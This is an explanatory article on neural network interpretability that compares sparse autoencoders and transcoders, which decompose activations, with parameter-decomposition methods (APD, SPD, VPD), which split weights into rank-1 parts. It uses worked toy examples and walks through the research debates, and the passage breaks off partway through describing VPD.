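# Parameter-space versus activation-space decomposition in neural network interpretability

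## What does it mean to decompose a network's activations or its parameters?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training produces large tables of unlabeled numbers, so researchers usually begin with decomposition. They split the network they are studying, called the target model, into parts small enough to examine one at a time, then work out what each part does. Activation-based decomposition splits the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Parameter decomposition splits its parameters, which are set during training and stay the same for every input.

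*Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a 2025 post from Goodfire, an interpretability company that develops parameter methods, compares activations to the variables of a running program and parameters to its source code. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because source code is already divided into named functions, while a network's parameters have only the divisions that a researcher's method gives them.

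### Activations and parameters

A layer of a neural network takes in a vector, which is a list of numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix, which is a rectangular table of numbers. Each number in the result is a sum of the input numbers, weighted by one row of the matrix. The layer then applies a nonlinearity to each result. This is a simple fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without nonlinearities, any stack of layers would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. The vectors are called activations, and the entries of the matrices are called parameters, or weights.

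Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called its residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) follows the usual description, in which every layer "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it. A layer writes by computing a vector and adding it to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

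An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its standard formula as W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the residual stream, σ is the nonlinearity, and b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the neurons. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each layer contains several heads. Each head uses two matrices (query and key) to compute how strongly one token should draw on each of the others, and two more (value and output) to carry information from those tokens into the first token's residual stream.

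Most direct comparisons between the two families use one small transformer, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It has four layers, about 67 million parameters, a residual stream of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Even in a model this small, each W₁ matrix holds about 2.4 million weights, too many to read one by one.

### Why neurons make poor units

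The obvious way to divide a network is into the parts its architecture defines, such as neurons, attention heads and layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network would be perfectly accurate. But it would be needlessly long, and its units would not match distinct functions. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models.

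A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Under the superposition hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A layer in superposition uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent the additional features. This causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

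In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and h is 0, as it is when neither is present. If each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, both appear in one in ten thousand. So one dimension can carry two features almost without loss, provided that the features are rare and the readout is nonlinear.

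Networks can store computations in superposition too. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that compute the absolute values of more inputs than they have neurons, and they suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. Superposition can therefore mean more circuits than dimensions, as well as more features than dimensions. A method that splits weights may then have to find more mechanisms in a matrix than the matrix has rows or columns.

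Superposition is less well established in large language models than its popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis there, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. For example, if two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both features, even though the features do not interfere with each other. Polysemantic neurons show only that the neuron is often the wrong unit and that researchers need another way to choose the parts of a decomposition.

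### One matrix, split two ways

Parameter decomposition builds its parts from outer products. The outer product of two vectors U and V, written UVᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is Uᵢ times Vⱼ. Multiplying this matrix by an input x gives U scaled by the dot product of V and x (the sum of the products of their matching entries), so the output is zero when x is perpendicular to V. V is the read direction because it determines which inputs the matrix responds to, and U is the write direction because it determines what the matrix adds to the output.

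The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that sum to it. A rank-1 matrix is a single outer product, about the simplest kind of matrix. In the 67-million-parameter model, a rank-1 matrix the size of W₁ can be written with 3,840 numbers, while W₁ itself takes 2.4 million.

Let W be the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). It is the sum of two rank-1 matrices:

- A, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), which has read direction (1, 0) and write direction (2, 0);
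- B, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), which has read direction (0, 1) and write direction (0, 1).

On the input (1, 0), A returns (2, 0) and B returns (0, 0), so the output is (2, 0) and deleting B would not change it. On the input (0, 1), only B contributes.

However, W can be split in other ways. Let C have write direction (1, 1) and read direction (1, ½), and let D have write direction (1, −1) and read direction (1, −½). C and D also sum exactly to W, but on the input (1, 0), C returns (1, 1) and D returns (1, −1), so both are necessary to get (2, 0). Infinitely many splits are exact, so requiring the parts to sum to the original weights isn't enough to choose one. Parameter methods also require that as few parts as possible be necessary on any one input, which favours A and B here. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the 2026 work gives the example that if the weights encode that Paris is the capital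 of France, it should be possible to remove that knowledge on a prompt that doesn't need it without changing the output.

The best way to split a matrix depends on which inputs the researcher tries, even though the weights stay the same. A and B are the better split only because the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the inputs had been (1, 2) and (1, −2), C alone would handle (1, 2), D alone would handle (1, −2), and A and B would both be necessary for each input.

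We can also describe the same event in terms of activations. The output was (2, 0). Given a learned list of directions that includes (1, 0) and (0, 1), we can write the output as 2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1). This description is also sparse, and it may be very informative if (1, 0) turns out to correspond to something recognisable. But it doesn't specify how the output was computed. A different matrix, with rows (2, 5) and (0, 1), also maps (1, 0) to (2, 0), and the description of that output would be identical. The two matrices give different outputs for the input (0, 1), which W maps to (0, 1) and the other matrix maps to (5, 1).

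It would be unfair to judge activation-based methods on a single input, since researchers fit them to very many. Some of these methods learn the map from a layer's input to its output, so a dataset that contained both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would expose the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues object to the functional form of these methods, meaning the kind of formula they use to turn inputs into outputs. Activation-based methods replace the target model's matrices and nonlinearities with a different, simpler formula. Even where the formula's outputs match the model's, it is hard to trace a piece of the formula back to particular weights.

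### Four measures

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. The 67-million-parameter target model has a loss of 2.71, which (with natural logarithms, the usual convention) corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 15 for the correct token. Uniform guessing over its vocabulary of 50,277 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. When researchers replace part of a model with its decomposition, the rise in this loss is one measure of how much the replacement degrades the model.

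This measure can miss differences, because a replacement could lose accuracy on some tokens, gain it on others and end up with the same average. KL divergence is stricter, since it compares the replacement with the target model instead of with the text. It is the average, over possible next tokens, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the target model's probability to the replacement's, weighted by the target model's probabilities. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the target model puts 50% on each of two tokens and the replacement puts 90% on one and 10% on the other, the divergence is about 0.51.

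L0 is the average number of parts active at a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser decomposition. In the toy example, splitting into A and B gives an L0 of 1 on the input (1, 0), while splitting into C and D gives an L0 of 2. Comparing L0 between parameter-based and activation-based methods requires care, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, because each of their rank-1 parts belongs to a single weight matrix, while a single unit in some activation-based methods writes to several layers.

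Variance explained, a measure applied to activations, is 1 minus the ratio of a reconstruction's average squared error to the variance of the original. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a constant guess at the average scores 0. For the two features stored in one number, each present on one input in a hundred, the ReLU readout scores about 0.99, while the best linear readout scores at most 0.5. The measure weights a direction by how much it varies, which Shi and colleagues warn can differ from how much the direction affects behaviour. For example, an activation might have two independent entries, one varying over a range a hundred times wider than the other, in a network whose later layers use only the narrow one. A reconstruction that returned the wide entry perfectly and replaced the narrow one with its average would explain 99.99% of the variance but lose all the information the later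 layers use.

### How the two families developed

Activation-space decomposition is the older approach. Its mathematics comes from sparse coding, which vision researchers were using in the 1990s. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues each used sparse autoencoders to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few learned directions. In June 2024, a paper by Dunefsky and colleagues applied transcoders, which rebuild an MLP layer's output from its input. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version to trace how a model arrives at particular answers.

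Parameter decomposition followed in January 2025, when Braun and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, split the weights of toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Later that year several of the same people, by then at Goodfire, published a version that was more stable and needed less computation, still on toy networks. In April 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues, at Goodfire and the research programme MATS, published the group's first version that decomposed a full language model. They also trained that model and ran most of the head-to-head comparisons, and Shi and colleagues, who were not involved, note that no third party has audited the work, so its figures call for the same caution as any developer's own benchmark.

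Four criteria are central to comparing the two families. The first is faithfulness, or whether the parts reflect how the target model computes its output rather than merely reproducing that output in another way. The second is editing, or whether a person who understands a part can change it and get the intended change in behaviour without side effects. The third is reliability on new inputs, or whether explanations hold outside the finite sample of data used to fit the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the mismatch of functional form to hurt activation-based methods on both editing and new inputs, but this prediction needs to be checked against measurements. The fourth is practicality, which includes how much compute a method needs and how large a model it has been applied to. Activation-based methods are well ahead on model size: researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on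 every layer of models with billions of parameters, while the largest model in which they have split the weights of every layer has 67 million.

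## How do activation-based methods rebuild what a network computes?

In all activation-based methods, researchers run the target model over a large body of text, record its activations at one or more points, and train a second, sparser model to predict them. The methods differ in which activations the second model predicts and in the formula it uses, so some second models describe an intermediate state of the network, while others approximate one of its computations.

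### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation vector h and learns to return the same vector. It first encodes h, multiplying it by an encoder matrix E and adding a constant vector b. A nonlinearity then sets most of the results to zero. Finally the SAE decodes what is left, multiplying it by a decoder matrix D and adding another constant vector c:

a = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·a + c

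Each entry of a is a latent, and there are usually many more latents than entries in h. Row i of E determines how strongly latent i responds to h, and column i of D is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction. So ĥ is a weighted sum of a few columns of D, and researchers treat those columns as candidate features. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

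The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

In the earlier example of two features stored in one number h, the readouts ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) have the form of SAE latents. With decoder columns 1 and −1, they rebuild h exactly, and at most one is active at a time.

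The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active. Suppose h is 1 and the decoder column has length 1. (Researchers have to control this length, or training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.) The loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the latent is 0.9 instead of 1. Many newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by changing the middle step. TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

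An SAE's reconstruction replaces a state of the network only when someone wants to test the SAE. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace h with its reconstruction ĥ at one layer and leave all the later layers unchanged. If the target model's predictions hardly get worse, ĥ has kept most of what the later layers needed from h. The test doesn't show how the earlier layers produced h, and the SAE doesn't describe that process either.

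### Per-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder has the same formula as an SAE. Dunefsky and colleagues, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write that the two differ only in the training objective. The transcoder's input x is the vector that enters an MLP layer, and its output has to match the vector that leaves:

z = ReLU(E·x + b)

TC(x) = D·z + c

A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input x. Its training loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the second term encourages its hidden activations z to be sparse. Because the transcoder replaces the MLP's computation, researchers test it by putting it in the MLP's place and measuring how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises.

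Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this change because SAEs make computation hard to trace. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and asks how a latent in the first affects a latent in the second. The effect passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so it changes from one input to the next. A transcoder latent spans the whole MLP, with a read direction on the input side, a write direction on the output side, and no neurons in between.

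This convenience did not seem to make transcoders less accurate. On three language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on the trade-off between L0 and added loss. However, they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed transcoders.

### Cross-layer transcoders

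When researchers train a transcoder on every layer, similar latents often turn up in several layers in a row, because networks can build up a signal gradually. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, working at the AI company Anthropic, dealt with this repetition by using cross-layer transcoders. A latent in one of these reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. If aₖ is the vector of latents that read at layer k, the rebuilt MLP output at layer j is

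ŷⱼ = D₁→ⱼ·a₁ + D₂→ⱼ·a₂ + … + Dⱼ→ⱼ·aⱼ

A cross-layer transcoder has one encoder per layer and a separate decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer. The smaller of the two target models has 17 MLP layers, so its transcoder needs 17 encoders and 153 decoders.

All the layers train together. The loss adds up the squared errors ‖ŷⱼ − yⱼ‖² over the layers, where yⱼ is the true MLP output, and then adds a penalty for each latent:

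λ·tanh(c·‖Dᵢ‖·aᵢ)

Here c is a constant and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the norm of latent i's concatenated decoder vectors. Tanh rises steadily for small inputs and levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent adds about λ to the penalty however large its activation gets. The total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active latents.

Joining the decoder vectors reduces the penalty on a latent that writes to several layers. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate latents would have lengths adding up to 4. One early latent will therefore often incur a smaller penalty than a chain of later ones. This shortens explanations considerably. On one prompt that asks for a country by analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. However, the cross-layer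 transcoder may also skip steps that the target model takes.

A cross-layer transcoder replaces every MLP in the target model and leaves the attention layers in place. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their small model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

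With all its MLPs replaced, the small model's most likely next token matched the target model's on half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the target model got right with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy cases. The mismatches arise partly because errors compound. Each layer of the replacement model receives an input that is already slightly wrong, while training used only the target model's own activations.

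### Mixtures of linear transforms

A transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, and only the amount varies. A mixture of linear transforms is more flexible. Each of its parts is a whole matrix Mᵢ with a gate gᵢ(x), a number that is zero on most inputs:

ŷ = g₁(x)·M₁x + g₂(x)·M₂x + … + gₙ(x)·Mₙx

Like a transcoder, the mixture replaces an MLP and is trained to rebuild the MLP's output from its input. Its loss also combines reconstruction error with a penalty, here on the gates, so that only a few matrices are used at once.

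The extra flexibility helps when a layer applies the same transformation to many inputs. For example, if an MLP rotates a two-dimensional plane by 90 degrees, a mixture can do this with one matrix and one gate. A transcoder can also do it exactly, with four latents, one for each direction along each axis. But two are usually active at once, and a reader has to work out that the four together implement one rotation.

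Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, present the method as work in progress and warn that many of their results are incomplete. The evidence is somewhat firmer for a similar method, the Mixture of Decoders. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, expand a trained MLP layer into tens of thousands of specialised sublayers and make the choice of sublayers sparse, rather than the choice of neurons. In language models of up to 3 billion parameters, they report a significantly better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than with transcoders.

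These matrices can look a lot like the parts of a parameter decomposition, especially if they have low rank. But they are trained only to reproduce the MLP's output, so they need not add up to any weight matrix in the target model.

### The argument about functional form

A transcoder has the same form as an MLP, W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, but a different width and nonlinearity. Each MLP in the 67-million-parameter model has 3,072 neurons and uses GELU, a smooth nonlinearity shaped roughly like ReLU. A transcoder for one of these MLPs would typically be much wider and use ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK.

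A transcoder's latents don't correspond to any of the target model's weights. The transcoder's loss depends on the MLP only through the MLP's outputs, so two MLPs with different weights but the same outputs on the training text could end up with the same transcoder.

A transcoder can also represent functions that the target model can't. Imagine an MLP with a single ReLU neuron whose input is one number, x. A graph of its output has at most one bend. A transcoder with three latents can compute

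ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. No single ReLU neuron can produce that bump. Now suppose the MLP computes plain ReLU(x), and x never went above 1 in the training data. The bump and the true function agree perfectly on that data. The sparsity penalty doesn't separate them either, because the two extra latents are zero on every training example and cost nothing.

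A ReLU transcoder also cannot exactly reproduce a single GELU neuron, because GELU is curved and a sum of ReLUs is made of straight segments. It can only approximate the curve, and a closer approximation needs more segments.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a replacement model may learn a different internal structure from the target model's. They argue that to prevent this, a researcher would need a fairly clear idea of the computation's form before choosing the replacement's architecture, but that form is part of what the researcher hoped to discover. In parameter decomposition, by contrast, any combination of parts is a set of weights that the original architecture could run.

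This argument shows that transcoder latents are not components of the target model, and that training doesn't ensure that they represent its computation correctly. It doesn't show that they usually misrepresent it. An explanation in English also has a different functional form from a neural network, but it can still describe the network's steps correctly.

Sharing the target's functional form doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. In the earlier example, the matrices C and D sum exactly to W, but they are a worse split than A and B on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that the graphs they draw between their own parts are incomplete. The graphs show how strongly one part influenced another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

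The argument has much less force against SAEs. An SAE supports a claim about a state, that h is roughly a certain mixture of directions. This claim can be true even if the target model contains nothing like the SAE's encoder. The SAE's directions could still be wrong, but that is a separate problem.

### What users get from these methods

People who use SAEs and transcoders mostly want to find out which concepts a model is working with, and they don't need labelled data or a list of concepts to look for. They train the decomposition first, then check whether the texts on which each latent is most active have something in common. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents, shuffled together so that they couldn't tell which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, and no pattern in one transcoder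 latent and four SAE latents. The sample was small and the judges had developed the method, though the shuffling guards against simple favouritism.

Transcoders also make it easy to work out how one latent affects another. An earlier latent's direct contribution to a later latent's input on the same token is the earlier latent's value multiplied by the dot product of its write direction with the later latent's read direction. If the value is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent adds 1.5. Only the value depends on the prompt, so a researcher can study the dot product without running the model.

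Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify latents this way without looking at the text that activated them. In one case, they picked a latent in the ninth of the 12 layers of GPT2-small, an early OpenAI language model. They traced its inputs back to the first layer and checked which vocabulary items would most strongly activate the latents there. The items were semicolons, years such as 1973, an opening bracket, and surnames or surname fragments such as "kowski". From these, they guessed that the latent responded to semicolons inside academic citations. When they then looked at the text that activated it most strongly, the examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

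Ameisen and colleagues extended this into attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs, and its edges give the size of each node's direct contribution to another. In one example, their small model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path ran through latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then through a group of latents that promote "DAG".

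Full graphs are far too big to read, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

Other groups have quickly taken up the approach. In *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, Lin (2025) announced a joint post on circuit tracing from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire.

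Researchers can also measure the reconstruction error directly by subtracting the rebuilt activation from the true one. Ameisen and colleagues add this error to their graphs as "error nodes", which have outputs but no inputs. With the errors included and the attention patterns held fixed, the graph's underlying model reproduces the target model's output exactly on the prompt being studied. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. If most of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, the user can tell that the graph has failed to explain it. For example, when the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capitalization, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

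Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive an upper limit on the target model's expected loss from the loss with an SAE in place, the average gap between that loss and the model's own, and how often new text needs latents that didn't appear in an earlier sample. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the limit was below the loss of uniform guessing. This is a weak test, though a badly broken SAE would fail it. They call the property predictive faithfulness, which is separate from whether an individual latent means what a researcher thinks it means.

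### Features of the activations or features of the model?

The argument about functional form mostly doesn't apply to SAEs, but another one does. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that methods which decompose each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find parts that make the recorded vectors easy to describe (features of the activations) instead of the parts that the model's computations use (features of the model). Their criticism covers SAEs, single neurons and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They partly exempt transcoders, because a transcoder has to learn something about how a layer turns inputs into outputs.

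Suppose a network takes in two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve in its data, but treats them as unrelated. The curve will still be there in the activations, and an SAE may use many latents to describe it. One reader replied that researchers can test for this by changing or removing a latent and checking whether the output changes as expected. This gives some evidence, but interventions will also seem to work if the SAE finds a direction that is only close to one the model uses, and it is hard to say what the ideal result would have looked like.

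In their next example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe each object with one latent ("red square") or two ("red" and "square"). The sparsity penalty favours using one, so the SAE learns four latents for combinations that the model never treats as units.

SAEs don't always combine features like this, as Chughtai and Bushnaq pointed out in the comments. If three latents from each of two groups are active at once, a dictionary with a latent for each combination needs 3 × 3 = 9 active latents, while one that represents the groups separately needs only 3 + 3 = 6, so the SAE won't combine them. In both cases, sparsity determines whether the SAE combines the features, and the model may not treat them the same way.

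A defender of SAEs answered that the choice hardly matters, because the effect of "red" on later layers can be recovered from the effects of "red square" and "red circle". The defender added that knowing the model represents colour and shape at all would itself be a big achievement. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same defence works for raw neurons, which contain all the information with no reconstruction error. They think the entire purpose of a decomposition is to work out the model's own features from what the model does downstream.

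The most technical example seems the hardest to answer. An MLP with ten ReLU neurons takes a number x and approximates x². The ten neurons span a ten-dimensional space, but the next step uses only one direction in it, the weighted sum that approximates x². An SAE or PCA on the neurons has to account for all ten dimensions and will probably not single out that direction. A commenter who tried the example found that PCA on the *gradients*, which measure how the output responds to each neuron, recovers it. This supports the example's point, since gradients carry information about the computation that the activations lack.

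If a layer had only one such circuit, a researcher could read the direction off the output weights. In a layer that computes 80,000 functions with 40,000 neurons, the circuits would overlap and the useful directions would be much harder to pick out. Bushnaq claims more generally in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model uses in its computation don't have to form a dictionary for its activations.

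Nobody in the discussion knew how often real language models behave like these toy examples. One commenter agreed that understanding the weights was the ultimate goal, but thought it unclear whether understanding activations was a useful step on the way. Chughtai and Bushnaq accepted that they had no conclusive argument, which is why their title includes "may be". Another commenter objected that understanding the weights would not be enough, because the same weights can be safe on one set of inputs and dangerous on another. Someone who understood a classifier's weights perfectly would still need to know what the two classes were. Activations are a natural place to look for that information because they come from actual inputs.

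Transcoders don't fully solve these problems either. A reader pointed out, and Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, that if an MLP simply rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve, a transcoder may still chop the curve into pieces and rotate each one separately. They suggested decomposing several layers together and penalising connections between latents as well as the latents themselves. A later post, *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, tried a version of this. Many of the latents and connections made sense, but the method sometimes still missed the direction that mattered for the computation, because it had split one general feature into several narrow ones. Chughtai and Bushnaq also suggested splitting the weights directly, which Apollo Research was already trying.

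## How are weights split into rank-1 parts?

To choose among the many possible ways of splitting a weight matrix into rank-1 parts, Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements in their 2026 work on the 67-million-parameter model:

- The parts sum to the target model's weights. A decomposition with this property is parameter-faithful.
- As few parts as possible are necessary on any one input.
- Removing the unnecessary parts, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues use this as their test of whether a decomposition is mechanistically faithful, meaning that its parts reflect how the network computes its output.
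- Each part is simple, in that it contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Dropping any of these conditions allows a bad decomposition. Without the first, anything that reproduces the network's outputs would qualify. Without the second, the matrices C and D from the earlier example would be as good as A and B. Without the fourth, we could call the whole network one part. The third is less obvious, and most of the changes between successive published methods concern it.

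The requirements also rest on the assumption that networks are modular and don't use all of their mechanisms on every input. If a network used all of them on every input, no method could split it this way.

### Why not use singular value decomposition?

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to split a matrix into rank-1 parts. It writes the matrix as a sum of outer products whose read directions are perpendicular to each other, and whose write directions are too. Each outer product has a size, called its singular value, and the number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the matrix.

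For the earlier matrix W, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), SVD gives A and B, with singular values 2 and 1. SVD uses only the matrix, so it gives A and B even for inputs such as (1, 2) and (1, −2), where C and D are the better split. It can't give C and D, because their read directions aren't perpendicular, as SVD requires.

SVD also can't produce more parts than the rank of the matrix, which is a problem if the network uses superposition. Suppose a matrix stores three features in two dimensions by sending them to (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We can split it into three rank-1 parts that each read one feature, so only one part is necessary when one feature is present. SVD gives only two parts. If one writes to the first output entry and the other to the second, then the second and third features each require both parts, and L0 averages 5/3 over the three features instead of 1.

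Bushnaq and colleagues describe their method as similar to SVD, but with more parts than the matrix's rank, each chosen for its effect on the rest of the network. If a later nonlinearity removes a part's output on some input, that part is unnecessary for that input, however large its singular value.

### The first method: whole networks as parts

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. They derived three requirements for the parts from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of the data is best. The parts should sum to the weights, few should be needed on any input, and each should be simple.

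In APD, each part has a value for every weight in the network. Braun and colleagues chose parts this large because a mechanism might be spread over several neurons, attention heads or layers. They argue that even if a fact, such as the sky being blue, is stored in scattered places in the network, a single vector of weights still holds it.

In each training step, APD first runs the target model and uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. It then adds up the parts with the highest estimates, runs the network with only those weights, and compares the new output with the original. The researcher sets a fixed number k that controls how many parts are kept. The loss penalises the difference between the two outputs and the difference between the sum of all the parts and the original weights. A third term penalises the singular values in the active parts, each raised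 to a power below 1, which pushes small singular values to zero and so favours low-rank parts.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions over several layers.

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) was impractical for anything larger than toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults in the method. First, every part takes as much memory as the whole network. Second, the results depend heavily on k, the number of parts assumed to be active on each input, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Third, APD uses gradients to choose the active parts, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part because they measure the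 effect of a tiny change. For example, if an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient through that choice will be close to zero, even when removing the part responsible would shift the attention to another token.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, April 2025) introduced L3D, a different approach that relies even more on gradients. L3D takes the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs on two inputs, then learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space so that each of these gradients can be rebuilt from a few of them. It drops the first requirement, that the parts sum to the weights. L3D worked well on toy models. On one attention block of a small language model, its reconstruction error was 40%, though most of the 100 directions seemed to have a recognisable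 role.

### Rank-1 parts and random removal

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, fixed all three of APD's faults, at least on toy models. It splits each matrix separately into rank-1 matrices called subcomponents, which take far less memory than APD's parts. The 67-million-parameter model has about 28 million weights outside its embeddings, so 10,000 APD-style parts would take about 280 billion numbers to store. The 38,912 subcomponents that the 2026 team used take about 121 million. SPD also doesn't need APD's simplicity term, because every subcomponent already has rank 1 and belongs to one matrix.

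SPD replaces gradients and k with a learned prediction of each subcomponent's causal importance. The causal importance at a given token is a number from 0 to 1, the smallest factor we can scale the subcomponent by without changing the output. A value of 1 means we have to leave the subcomponent alone, and 0 means we can remove it. Measuring this directly would take too many runs, so SPD trains a tiny MLP for each subcomponent to predict it. The MLP's only input is the dot product of the subcomponent's read direction with the incoming activation.

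SPD tests its predictions of which subcomponents are unnecessary by scaling those subcomponents down by random amounts and training the resulting network to match the target model's output. A separate penalty pushes the predicted importances toward zero. Training therefore determines the number of active parts, although that number still depends on how heavily the researcher weights the penalty.

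SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones that APD had struggled with, but Bushnaq and colleagues had not yet applied it to a language model.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. Christensen and Smith noticed that the tiny MLPs SPD uses to predict importance don't work well on text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" is probably more important for predicting what follows "manager", but an MLP that sees one token at a time may have to give both the same importance. They therefore added a small attention layer so the predictor could use other tokens. On a two-layer toy transformer, they found that SPD could match the full model's output with fewer parts than SVD. Their test on GPT-2 small covered only two sentences, so it falls far short of decomposing a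 language model.

### How VPD works, step by step

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is abbreviated VPD because APD was already taken. It keeps SPD's rank-1 subcomponents, learned importances and random removal. Its two main additions are removals chosen to do as much damage as possible and a new penalty that encourages simplicity.

VPD starts by writing each weight matrix as

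W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ

The number of subcomponents, C, may be larger than the number of rows or columns in W. Training adjusts all the read and write directions. Δ is W minus the sum of the subcomponents, so the subcomponents and Δ together sum to W exactly throughout training. But Δ can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of the model's computation. VPD therefore penalises Δ's size and sets its causal importance to 0 by definition, which means the model has to work without it.

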